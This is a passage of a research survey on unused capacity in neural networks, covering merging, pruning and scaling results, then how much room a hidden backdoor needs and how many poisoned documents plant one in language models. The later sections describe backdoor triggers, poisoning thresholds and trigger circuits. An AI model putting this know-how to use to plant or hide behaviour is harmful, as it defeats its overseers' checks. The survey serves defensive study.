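Longer fine-tuning also makes models harder to merge. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), image models averaged 88.4% accuracy on their own tasks after 256 training steps and 90.0% after 2,048. Yet merging the less trained models with task arithmetic, TIES or DARE gave about 3% higher accuracy. The same pattern appeared in T5 models with 220 million to 3 billion parameters. One possible explanation is that the extra training stores details that take up room. *Model Merging* (2026) gives another, based on gradients (the directions in which training moves the weights). The gradient for several tasks together is the sum of their separate gradients, so adding up the first steps of separate training runs gives the same result as one step of joint training. As each run moves further from the shared starting weights,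 the sum becomes a worse approximation of joint training.

*Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) provides further evidence by changing the experts before they are merged. It trains each expert to keep its behaviour on its own task while matching the pretrained model on inputs from the other tasks. This improved the merged models without making them larger.

Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, tested more directly what causes a collapse. For a merge of models A and B, Zhu ran the same input through four models and calculated, at every layer,

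cross-term = h(A and B) − h(A) − h(B) + h(neither)

where h is the layer's activations with the task vectors in brackets added. If task vector A alone raises an activation by 2, B alone raises it by 3, and the two together raise it by 6, the cross-term is 1. This is the part of the merged model's behaviour that the separate effects do not account for. Zhu then subtracted the cross-term from the activations of merged models that had collapsed. Their scores did not recover, in either of two ways of causing a collapse or at either of two model sizes.

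The damage therefore came from the sum of the task vectors' separate effects. A change that helps with one task can disturb the activations for another, even if the two changes don't interact.

Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, also found that whether a change survives merging depends a lot on the change itself. They trained 639 adapters, each correcting one wrong answer about a person, place or other entity, and repeatedly merged each one with random others. Adapters that always survived these merges did so even alongside adapters that rarely survived. The best predictor of survival was how close the pretrained model already was to the right answer. The size of the change to the weights had a correlation of only 0.10 with survival. An answer the model almost gave anyway needs only a small push, which may still be enough after merging weakens it. But the survey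 *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes other work in which the merging method and the partner tasks also mattered.

### Packing in tasks by training

Merging experiments mostly measure how well the merging method works, so finding out how many tasks fit into a network requires training it on them. The main experiments of this kind date from 2017 to 2021 and used image classifiers much smaller than current language models. With language models, developers now often train a separate adapter for each task instead.

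PackNet, a 2017 method, prunes a network and trains the freed weights on the next task. Mallya and Lazebnik used it to put four tasks into VGG-16, starting with a network trained on ImageNet and adding the recognition of bird species, car models and flowers. The table shows the error rates when the first round of pruning freed half or three quarters of the weights.

| Task | Separate networks | Half freed | Three quarters freed |
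|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.4% | 29.3% | 30.9% |
| Birds | 22.6% | 25.7% | 25.0% |
| Cars | 14.0% | 18.1% | 15.8% |
| Flowers | 8.7% | 10.1% | 9.8% |

The packed network took up 595 megabytes, compared with 2,173 for four separate networks. Freeing more weights at the start helped the new tasks and hurt the original one, so the tasks were competing for capacity well before it ran out. With half the weights freed, the first new task had 67 million available and the third still had 37 million. But the error rate on the cars task rose from 16.0% when it was added first to 18.3% when it was added second and 19.9% when it was added third.

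Each new task can also rely on the frozen weights of earlier ones, so the number of weights it takes up understates how many it uses. With this help, the car task needed only about 5% of the network's weights to reach an error rate of 17.8%. When the researchers freed whole filters (the image-network counterpart of neurons) instead of single weights, they could free only about 30% and add one task, and error rates were much higher.

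PackNet performs one task at a time. Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020), in *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, set a harder test, in which a network has to classify several unrelated images at once. They reasoned that if pruning can remove 70% to 80% of the connections, three or four independent subnetworks should fit. In a network with 36 million parameters, trained on small photographs, almost every internal unit came to respond to only one of the images, though the training did not explicitly require this division. Each subnetwork's accuracy declined slowly as more were added. On the harder ImageNet photographs, capacity was already a constraint with two independent subnetworks, and letting them share features helped.

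The limit on how many subnetworks fit was partly due to the training method. *Ex uno plures* (2021) found that three subnetworks could significantly reduce accuracy in ResNet18, a smaller classifier, but a different training method, orthogonal dropout, fitted many more into the same network. The paper suggests that the original method struggles because the network has to learn for itself that the images are unrelated.

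The largest number of tasks comes from a successor to PackNet, *Supermasks in Superposition* (Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020), which taught one network 2,500 tasks without any forgetting. Each task was to recognize handwritten digits whose pixels had been rearranged in a different fixed order. The network's weights are random and never change, so everything it learns is in the masks, one for each task. On a set of tasks made from ImageNet, the masked network reached 89.6% accuracy with 195 megabytes of storage, while separate networks reached 92.6% with 10,223 megabytes. In this basic version, the weights never fill up, but each new task requires storing another mask.

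## Whether the unused share grows with model size

The networks in these packing experiments had at most about 140 million weights. The largest language model in Li's study of factual recall has more than 10,000 times as many. A larger network will usually have more removable weights because it has more weights in total, but the removable share need not be larger.

Suppose a model with one billion weights can lose 30% of them. If a model with ten billion weights can also lose 30%, the removable amount grows from 300 million to 3 billion. If the larger model needs only 700 million weights, as the smaller one does, its removable share is 93%. If training puts nearly all the extra weights to use, the share might fall to 5%, but the amount would still grow to 500 million.

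For hidden behaviour, the amount of unused capacity matters more than the share, because a behaviour that needs a million weights could fit into any of these models. The share is better evidence of whether training tends to fill the available capacity.

### Wider image classifiers

In *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models*, Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024) asked whether neural networks obey a version of Parkinson's law, which says that work expands to fill the time available. They trained small image classifiers of different widths on the same task, then removed the smallest weights in each layer, 2% at a time and without retraining, until accuracy had dropped by 5%. The table shows the results for simple networks that recognize handwritten digits, the only type they tested over a fifty-fold range of widths.

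| Width, relative to the standard network | Weights | Share removable | Weights still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24,000 | 29% | 17,000 |
| 0.5 | 126,000 | 49% | 64,000 |
| 1 | 266,000 | 57% | 115,000 |
| 2 | 592,000 | 61% | 231,000 |
| 5 | 1,931,000 | 68% | 622,000 |

The widest network still needed 37 times as many weights as the narrowest, although both had learned the same task. It could lose 68% of its weights, but it could have lost 94% if it had needed only as many as the standard network.

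The removable share grew with width in three of the four settings Schoots and colleagues tested, though much more slowly than it would have if all the extra weights had been unnecessary. It more than doubled in the networks in the table. In another design, it rose from 22% to 64% with one training algorithm. With a different algorithm, it rose from 44% to 68% between the two narrowest versions and then hardly changed. Schoots and colleagues conclude, however, that the share is largely invariant to size. That fits their residual networks, a deeper design, which could lose 45% to 47% of their weights at every width.

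Some of the weights that pruning could not remove may have been unnecessary for the task. In Matveev and colleagues' teacher–student experiment, ten hidden neurons were enough for the task, but pruning without retraining still had to keep more weights in wider networks. A wide network may spread a simple solution over many weights, and pruning one weight at a time can't consolidate it into fewer.

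*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2021) studied whole neurons and filters, which it calls units, in networks from a quarter to four times the standard width. It distinguishes two ways a unit can be unnecessary. A unit is prunable if deleting it hardly changes the output, and redundant if its activity is a weighted sum of the activity of other units in its layer. This is a narrower sense of "redundant" than the rest of this report uses.

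The twin neurons from the temperature network show that a neuron can be redundant without being prunable. With outgoing weights of 1 and 1, each twin is both. With outgoing weights of 101 and −99, the scores are the same because the weights still add up to 2, and either twin's activity still predicts the other's perfectly. But deleting the first twin now makes every answer "no". Removing it safely requires correcting the other twin's outgoing weight at the same time.

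On ImageNet, doubling a network's width doubled the number of units but multiplied the measure of prunable units by 3.15 to 3.86, so the prunable share grew. The measure of redundant units grew by a factor of 1.79 to 2.20, about as fast as the number of units. The prunable share can't keep growing by more than half with each doubling, because it would soon pass 100%, so its growth must slow in wider networks.

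Casper and colleagues also found that the random starting weights affected which kind of unnecessary unit appeared. They trained two sets of AlexNet classifiers that differed only in how widely the starting weights varied. In the set with less variation, resistance to the deletion of random units rose sharply with network width. In the other set, it rose much less, but units became more strongly correlated as width increased. Someone who tested only by deleting units would have concluded that the second set had little extra capacity.

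### Language models of different sizes

Some pruning results for language models also suggest that the unused share grows with model size. For example, removing half the weights with Wanda did far less damage to the largest LLaMA-2 model than to the smallest.

In *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs*, Moumen, Sun and Woodland (2026) compared six language models after connecting each to a network that processes recorded speech. They removed the block of consecutive layers across which the model's activations changed least, then briefly trained the connection to the speech network and a small adapter on the layer after the gap. The table shows the largest share of layers each model could lose before its word error rate (roughly, transcription mistakes per hundred words) rose by more than a quarter on any of three sets of recordings.

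| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6.3% (1 billion) | 39.3% (3 billion) | 43.8% (8 billion) |
| Qwen2.5 | 25.0% (1.5 billion) | 30.6% (3 billion) | 28.6% (7 billion) |

Moumen and colleagues conclude that larger models have proportionally more excess capacity. However, most of the increase is between the smallest and middle models, and the share fell slightly from the middle Qwen model to the largest. The smallest Llama model's low share may be due to pruning rather than size. Meta made its small Llama-3.2 models by pruning Llama-3.1-8B, so it may already have removed the layers that were easiest to do without. But Meta made the three-billion-parameter model the same way, and it could still lose 39.3% of its layers.

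The allowed increase in errors is also generous. Llama-3.1-8B's error rate on clear audiobook recordings rose from 2.65% to 3.28% after 14 of its 32 layers were removed. The unpruned three-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 2.25% on the same recordings. Transcription needs only some of a language model's abilities, and nobody tested whether the pruned models could still answer questions.

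In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) pruned a more varied group of language models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They removed the smallest weights across the whole network without retraining, then measured how much the loss rose on written solutions to mathematical problems. A rise of 1 in the loss multiplies perplexity by about 2.7. The table shows some of the results.

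| Model | Loss increase, 30% of weights removed | Loss increase, 50% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.49 | 4.72 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.00 | 1.31 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.31 | 13.78 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.68 | 17.10 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 4.04 | 15.21 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| OLMo-3-32B | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The larger Qwen3 and OLMo-3 models mostly tolerated pruning better than the smaller ones. But among the three Gemma-3 models in the table, the 12-billion-parameter model did best with 30% of the weights removed, and the 27-billion-parameter model did worst. The ranking can also change with the test. On questions that require combining several facts, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model did better than both.

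Tolerance for pruning differed widely between model families. Removing 30% of the weights multiplied perplexity by about 1.01 in OLMo-3-32B and 57 in Gemma-3-27B, a model of similar size. Cheng and colleagues conclude that no single property, including size and length of training, determines how well a model tolerates compression. They do not conclude that family matters more than size.

The Gemma result is also hard to interpret because it comes from magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights. Magnitude pruning ruined OPT-175B at a sparsity that hardly affected it under SparseGPT. The large Gemma model may have plenty of removable weights that are not its smallest ones.

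### How well larger models compensate for damage

Self-repair, a network's ability to make up for a lost part, could change with size differently from the number of idle parts. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) measured self-repair in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". A set of attention heads, which the researchers call retrieval heads, finds the right name earlier in the sentence and raises its logit. A logit is the number a model gives each possible next token before converting these numbers to probabilities. The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", so an increase of 0.5 multiplies the odds of "Mary" over "John" by about 1.65.

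Gupta and colleagues switched off the most important retrieval heads and tracked what happened to the score. Every head and every layer of neurons adds something to the score or subtracts something from it, so one can write the total change as

H = D − R − B − N

D is the deficit, the amount that the switched-off heads had been adding. H is the harm, the amount by which the score fell. The other three terms are forms of repair. R comes from copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the logit of the name the model is about to give. When the retrieval heads provide a weaker signal, the copy-suppression heads suppress the name less. B is the net change in what all the other heads and neurons contribute. N is the remainder, which comes from a step that rescales the activations just before the output. The equation is always true because of how N is defined, so the findings are the sizes of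 the terms.

Switching off the same number of heads does more damage in some models than in others, so the researchers adjusted the damage to give each model a deficit of roughly 0.8 logits.

| Model | Deficit (D) | Less suppression (R) | Other parts (B) | Rescaling (N) | Harm (H) | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | 128% |
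| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smallest models repaired all of the damage and ended up slightly more confident of the right name than before, while the three largest repaired less than half. The difference is closer to a single drop between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters than to a steady decline. In a separate comparison at a deficit of 0.5 logits, the smallest model again repaired all of the damage, and the largest was left with about 0.38 logits of it.

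This does not show that the larger models had less unused capacity. Most of the repair in the smallest model came from heads that had been lowering the right answer's score and then lowered it less, rather than from spare heads taking over. These heads had been lowering the score by 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 logits in the largest model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models raise the right name's score too much in their middle layers and lower it later, whereas large models raise it by about the right amount the first time. They observed that this overshoot and the later suppression broadly developed together during training, but did not test whether one causes the other.

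The largest models still had backup heads. When the researchers stopped the main backup heads of the 12-billion-parameter model from reacting to the damage, the harm rose from 0.58 to 0.88 logits. It took 34 heads to account for most of the positive response in this model, but only one in the 1-billion-parameter model. Other heads may have reacted in the opposite direction and cancelled much of the help, but this is untested.

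Repair also declined with model size when the researchers damaged the retrieval heads by rounding their weights to 4 bits. The share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest, and from 41% to 98% between OPT models with 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters. But when they switched off half of all the heads at random, leaving the copy-suppression heads on, repair did not steadily decline with size. It did so only when they picked the unluckiest of as many as 200,000 random selections, those that included the most important retrieval heads.

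A larger model could therefore have a greater share of unneeded heads and still lose more performance when the needed ones are damaged. The experiments also cover only one skill, tested with sentences built from 30 templates. Many tests would not detect the harm, because the largest model's score started at 4.3 logits and losing 0.58 still left "Mary" far ahead of "John".

### What else changes with size

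Models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too, and one of the most important is the amount of training text per parameter. The Pythia models were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, which is about 730 tokens per parameter for the smallest model in the table and 25 for the largest. If a large model is easier to compress than a small one, that may be because it had less to learn relative to its size.

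Some evidence suggests that longer training makes a model harder to compress. The Pythia models that Urdshals and colleagues rounded and the small bilingual model of Marek and colleagues both had less slack later in training. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Ouyang and colleagues, *Low-bit quantization favors undertrained LLMs*.

To separate the effects of model size and training length, Cheng and colleagues pruned Pythia models of three sizes at three stages of training, after 34, 134 and 300 billion tokens. A formula that included the number of parameters, the number of tokens and the loss before pruning predicted the damage to mathematics better than one without them, with an average error of 0.25 rather than 0.41. For question answering, including them made the predictions worse, raising the error from 0.50 to 0.81.

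The details of training can matter as much as size. Schoots and colleagues trained one type of network with two common algorithms, Adam and Adagrad. At half the standard width, the networks could lose 46% of their weights after training with Adam and 68% after training with Adagrad. Quadrupling the width of the Adam networks raised the removable share only to 64%. A comparison between two families of language models includes many such differences in training, and developers often publish few details about them.

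How much capacity a network uses depends on how difficult its task is. Garg and colleagues' VGG11 and VGG19 classifiers used about the same number of parameters on CIFAR-10, which left about 72% of the smaller network unused and 87% of the larger. Using more weights would do little to improve a classifier that is already right nearly every time. But there is always another fact or style to learn when predicting text from the internet, so results from small classifiers may not carry over to language models.

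The tolerance can favour either large or small models. If it is a fraction of the original error rate, better models face a stricter limit. Moumen and colleagues allowed pruning to raise the error rate by a quarter of its original value, or 0.5 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B, which began at 2.01% on clear recordings. When they also fine-tuned the language model with an adapter, the error rate before pruning fell to 1.70%, so the limit tightened to about 0.4 points. The share of layers the model could lose fell from 28.6% to 17.9%. Fine-tuning may have put more layers to use, but the stricter limit may also explain some of the drop.

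### Whether well-trained models waste capacity

People who follow this research disagree about what it implies for large language models. They laid out the main arguments in an online debate in 2026, where one side held that a larger network helps mainly because it gives training more subnetworks to choose from. The solution could then be quite small, as in the lottery ticket hypothesis, and most of the weights would be unnecessary once training had found it.

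The other side objected that, if so, trained language models could be compressed enormously, and large ones more than small ones. On this view, well-trained models do have some unused parameters, but not nearly that many. If a network can learn a useful general method with a small part of its weights, it will do so and use the rest to learn more methods. If it runs out of methods to learn, it can memorize more text.

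Defenders of the first view replied that lottery-ticket pruning can find the small network but is far too expensive to use on large models. They also cited two pieces of evidence that larger models are more compressible. The first was that the effective dimension of image classifiers falls as they get larger. This measure uses the curvature of the loss in each independent direction, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and a constant z that the researcher chooses:

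effective dimension = λ₁ / (λ₁ + z) + λ₂ / (λ₂ + z) + …

A direction adds almost 1 to the effective dimension if its curvature is far above z, and almost nothing if its curvature is far below z. If z is 1 and a network has three directions with curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01, its effective dimension is 0.99 + 0.5 + 0.01, or 1.5.

The sceptics pointed out that the calculation used only the 100 or so largest curvatures, in networks with 100,000 to 1.6 million weights. Each direction adds less than 1, so the result could never have been above about 100. The researchers had argued that the remaining curvatures were too small to matter, but that depends on z. If a million more directions each have a curvature of a thousandth of z, together they add about 1,000, ten times as much as the first 100 could. With a much larger z they would add little, but the measure would then count only the directions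 in which the network is most sensitive. The sceptics found it implausible that 100 directions could be enough for a network to do well on CIFAR-100.

Matveev and colleagues' results support this objection, because their behavioural recovery rank levelled off in wider networks only when the tolerance was loose. A falling effective dimension may therefore accurately describe the most sensitive directions without showing that the others are free.

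The second piece of evidence came from researchers working on generalization bounds, who found that larger language models were more compressible. These bounds are mathematical guarantees about how well a model will do on new text, and they are stronger when the model can be described in fewer bits. However, the researchers trained their models from the start in a restricted way that kept them easy to describe, rather than compressing ordinary language models. The sceptics noted that these models were much worse at predicting text than ordinary ones, and that their output looked like a jumble of words. Their compressibility is therefore weak evidence about how compressible good models are.

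The sceptics also doubted most reports that models are highly prunable. They suspected that researchers had either tested undertrained models or accepted too much damage. The evidence on training length supports the suspicion about undertraining, and several of the pruning results fit the one about damage. The small Qwen model, for example, lost its ability to solve word problems, but its average score didn't show this.

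The needed part of a network might be spread across all its weights, so that deleting single weights damages it even when much of the network is unnecessary. But researchers have also removed directions, which are combinations of many weights, along which the loss hardly curves. Such directions are common in trained networks, but the loss can be flat for more than one reason.

Redundant neurons are one reason a network's loss has almost no curvature in some directions. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues* (2026) traces such directions to weakly broken symmetries, in a small student–teacher network and in one trained on CIFAR-10. A symmetry is a way of changing the weights that leaves the output the same. For example, if two neurons have identical incoming weights, raising one's outgoing weight and lowering the other's by the same amount doesn't change the output. If the neurons are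 only nearly identical, the output changes slightly, and the curvature is small instead of zero. The network can't learn anything new by moving along such a direction, since its output hardly changes. But the flatness is a sign that one of the two neurons could take on another task if its incoming weights changed too.

The loss can also be flat because the network rarely uses a direction. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used curvature to find where language models and vision transformers store memorized material. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary by the interpretability company where they work, describes the method:

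1. Run the model on a random sample of its training text and record its activations and gradients.
2. Use these to estimate in which directions the loss curves most.
3. Split each weight matrix into components along these directions.
4. Set the components with low curvature to zero.

Removing the flat components makes the model recite much less memorized text, so they were not empty. Merullo and colleagues note that the loss curves more sharply for memorized passages than for other text, but the components needed to recite them can still look flat because the method averages curvature over the whole sample. Suppose the model needs a certain direction to recite one passage in a million, and that direction has a curvature of 1,000 for that passage and zero for all the others. Its average curvature is 0.001, so an effective dimension with z set to 1 would count it as about a thousandth of a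 direction.

Some of the disagreement may be about which kind of knowledge fills a model. A method such as long division is short, and once a network has learned it, further weights add little. History and biology consist largely of details that a model cannot infer from one another. This fits Li's finding that newer models of a given size have improved at reasoning but not at recalling obscure facts. The older models probably used their weights inefficiently for reasoning. A large model could then contain a much smaller one that reasons equally well, and still have few weights to spare if it must also retain facts from its training data.

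## How much room a hidden behaviour needs

Even a model with few spare weights could have room for a hidden behaviour if the behaviour is small. Theoretical work gives conditions under which a classifier has room for one, and experiments with planted behaviours suggest that such behaviours can be very small.

### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum consider a class H of classifiers that answer "yes" or "no", such as all the functions that one network can compute with different weights. One of them, h*, labels every real input correctly. H can memorize k irrelevant sets on top of h* if there are k sets of inputs X₁, …, Xₖ with no members in common such that, for every choice of labels b₁, …, bₖ, some classifier h in H satisfies

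h(x) = bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ

h(x) = h*(x) with probability 1 for real inputs

The memorization capacity is the largest such k. For k = 3, there are eight ways to assign "yes" and "no" to the three sets, and H must contain a suitable classifier for each. Members of these sets must almost never appear in real data, because otherwise some of the eight classifiers would get real inputs wrong. The capacity can't exceed the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that H can label in every possible way.

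Two theorems connect this number to backdoors. They assume that an attacker can add mislabelled training examples containing a trigger that doesn't change the correct answer. They also assume that h* is in H, that each answer is correct for at least 2% of real inputs, and that the learner picks a classifier with the fewest training errors. Under these assumptions, an attack can succeed if and only if H can memorize at least one set of inputs containing an available trigger. The number of added examples sufficient for an attack depends on the VC dimension and the required reliability, but not on the amount of clean data.

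A linear classifier in three dimensions shows where the room comes from. Suppose all real inputs lie in a plane, so they have the form (x₁, x₂, 0), with x₁ between −3 and 3. The correct answer is "yes" when x₁ is positive. The trigger changes the third number from 0 to 1. Consider classifiers that answer "yes" when this score is positive:

score = x₁ + c · x₃

| Input | c = 0 | c = 5 | c = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
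| (2, 1, 0) | 2 (yes) | 2 (yes) | 2 (yes) |
| (−2, 1, 0) | −2 (no) | −2 (no) | −2 (no) |
| (2, 1, 1), with trigger | 2 (yes) | 7 (yes) | −3 (no) |
| (−2, 1, 1), with trigger | −2 (no) | 3 (yes) | −7 (no) |

The weight c has no effect on real inputs, so it can be chosen to determine the answer for every input with the trigger. The memorization capacity is therefore at least 1. In general, if the data occupy s of d dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s.

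If the real inputs instead covered every part of a solid ball around the origin, and no other inputs were possible, the capacity would be zero, because tilting the boundary between "yes" and "no" even slightly would mislabel some real inputs. But a more flexible classifier can have spare capacity even when the data leave no gaps. Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1, the correct answer switches once between "no" and "yes", and the classifier may switch up to five times. It can then assign any labels to two isolated points, since changing the label of each point uses two of the four remaining switches, one away from the correct answer and one back.

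An attack can also fail despite a free direction if the learner avoids large weights. In the table, c has to be above 3 to outweigh the lowest values of x₁. Manoj and Blum prove that if the trigger is small compared with the gap between the two classes, a learner that limits the size of its weights can't fit a sufficiently poisoned training set without errors. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (Manoj, 2025) restates the theory.

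Later theory asked when someone could notice a hidden change. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, let an attacker change a classifier's answer on a randomly chosen trigger and on at most a share ε of all inputs. A defender then has to judge whether a given input is the trigger. The best guaranteed success rate is about

1 − constant · VC dimension · ε

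but never below one half, which is what guessing achieves. The defender can learn from examples what the original classifier would have answered, but a more flexible class requires more examples, and these are then more likely to include altered ones. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a change that affects one input in a million, the failure rate is around one in a thousand, apart from the constant. For a VC dimension of a million, the guarantee may be no better than guessing. The result also allows the defender unlimited computing time.

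### Memorizing a second data set

Manoj and Blum's definition allows no loss of accuracy on real data, but an attacker might accept a small loss. In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) measured how much accuracy a classifier loses when it also has to memorize a second, unrelated data set. They trained networks on ordinary photographs together with synthetic images whose labels followed no learnable pattern.

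| Original task | Extra images | Extra images per original image | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of object | 49,000 | 0.98 | −0.69 |
| Ten kinds of object | 98,000 | 1.96 | −1.41 |
| Gender from a face | 110,000 | 2.0 | −0.36 |
| Gender from a face | 170,000 | 3.0 | −0.50 |
| Identity from a face | 55,000 | 1.0 | −2.62 |
| Identity from a face | 110,000 | 2.0 | −3.72 |

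The networks memorized most of the extra labels. Accuracy fell most on the hardest task, which involved more than 500 people. The object classifier's 98,000 extra labels held two bits each, or 196,000 bits in total. Another experiment in the paper implies that this network had roughly 460,000 weights, so it stored about 0.4 bits per weight. Accuracy had already started to fall at that level, which is below every estimate from the experiments with random data.

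Song and colleagues also varied the size of a face classifier while keeping the number of extra images at 11,000. Smaller and larger versions did about equally well on the original task, but the smaller ones memorized much less of the extra data. The larger versions' additional weights were therefore spare, at least for the original task.

Later experiments also found that image classifiers often have unused capacity. Graf, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks*, tested how tightly they could restrict a network in advance without raising its training error. They found substantial excess capacity for each task. *One system for learning and remembering episodes and rules* (2024) found that networks with excess capacity could learn general rules and unrelated individual cases together, with no consistent trade-off between the two. Networks with just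 enough capacity did worse at both and forgot more when they had to learn conflicting material.

Language models may have less unused capacity, because they train on far more text than they can memorize. Models became full in experiments by Morris and colleagues, and once a model is full, anything new it learns takes space from something else.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the cost of absorbing bad data. They trained language models on text of which a share ε was corrupted and compared them with models trained only on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text was roughly

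increase = C · εᵃ

Both C and a were larger in larger models. A larger C means more damage, but a larger a means the damage shrinks faster as the corrupted share gets smaller. If a were 1.5, for example, cutting the corrupted text to a hundredth would cut the damage to a thousandth. Halder and colleagues used much larger shares than attackers would need for a backdoor. If their formula still holds for tiny shares, the damage from a backdoor could easily be too small to notice.

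### The size of a small behaviour

A model may need to store very little to have a hidden behaviour. As a rough calculation, suppose it switches from English to French whenever nine particular tokens appear. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, identifying one token takes about 17 bits, and identifying all nine takes about 150. At 3.6 bits per weight, about 42 weights could store them.

Recognizing the tokens takes more weights than storing them. A neuron that reads from a layer with 4,096 dimensions has 4,096 incoming weights, so 100 such neurons have about 410,000, which is only 0.005% of the weights in a model with eight billion parameters. The estimate is low because the model can already use French. A behaviour that required the model to learn a new language would need far more room.

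In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that changing fewer than ten inactive neurons could be enough to give a language model a hidden behaviour, and that the change was often detectable in the weights.

### Poisoned examples and model size

A behaviour that fits into a model may still be hard to learn from a few examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and tried to make them produce gibberish after a trigger. The behaviour appeared in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but did not appear with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest.

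If the behaviour had been competing with clean text for limited capacity, more clean text should have made the behaviour harder to learn. But none of these models had trained on more than about 40 tokens per parameter, and Marek and colleagues' bilingual model still had spare capacity after 20 tokens per parameter. The result might therefore not hold for models trained for much longer.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that model size strongly affected how often a planted behaviour appeared. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then trained the models further on clean data to make them useful assistants. The table shows how often the behaviour appeared at least once in 32 attempts.

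| Parameters | Training tokens per parameter | First trigger | Second trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 167 | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 59 | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 25 | 92.7% | 10.5% |

All three models trained on the same amount of text, so they saw the same number of poisoned tokens. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association during later training. Alternatively, the smaller models may have had less spare capacity because they had seen more text per parameter. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. At every size, average scores on general tests were within one percentage point of those of clean models, so the behaviour displaced little that the tests could measure.

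The minimum number of examples varies between experiments. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs fine-tuning a four-billion-parameter model on a more complicated behaviour. The model never learned it reliably from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common from about 1,000. As in Souly and colleagues' experiments, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. The developers of the Apertus language models had planted a harmless behaviour using 50 conversations, each repeated twice. In early tests reported in *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), this behaviour did not appear reliably, perhaps because there were too few examples.

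These numbers measure how much repetition a model needs to learn a hidden behaviour, which may have little to do with how much capacity the behaviour takes up. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether more complex behaviours need more examples. When they continued training on clean text, the model's language-switching behaviour slowly became less reliable, even though nobody had tried to remove it.

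### Idle neurons and borrowed ones

A hidden behaviour takes up spare capacity if it uses idle neurons, but it may need hardly any if it relies on parts of the network already in use. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu and colleagues found that some neurons in backdoored image and speech classifiers were dormant on ordinary inputs and active only when the backdoor's trigger was present. Deleting the least active neurons in one layer reduced the success rate of a face-recognition backdoor from 99% to 0%, but a traffic-sign backdoor still worked 35% of the time, down from 98%. Another of their attacks used the same neurons for ordinary inputs and the backdoor, which shows that a backdoor doesn't require idle neurons.

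A backdoor in a language model can reuse the model's existing components even if nobody designed it to. The developers of Gaperon, a family of English and French models, planted harmless triggers during pretraining. Three Latin words make the models continue an English text in French, and another three make them continue in German. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) identified the ten attention heads that mattered most for each trigger and the ten that mattered most for the same language in ordinary text. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one.

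The two lists shared three to six of their ten heads in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43. Two random lists would have an expected overlap below 0.01. Removing the shared heads affected both ordinary German and the German trigger. It had no clear effect on French in the two larger models, which Lasnier and colleagues attribute to the large amount of French in the models' training data.

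In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the eight-billion-parameter model. Attention heads in a few early layers combine the trigger's nine tokens, and no single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that a detector trained on ordinary French doesn't recognize. In the last layer, neurons that also process ordinary French turn the signal into French words, and this step accounts for about 63% of the effect.

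The trigger thus has its own route but shares the last step with ordinary French. It is less certain that the route uses a direction unrelated to French, because ordinary French has no stable direction in many of the middle layers. The signal must still pass through those layers, since disrupting the activations at the trigger's last token in any layer stopped the switch, though it also harmed the model's other abilities.

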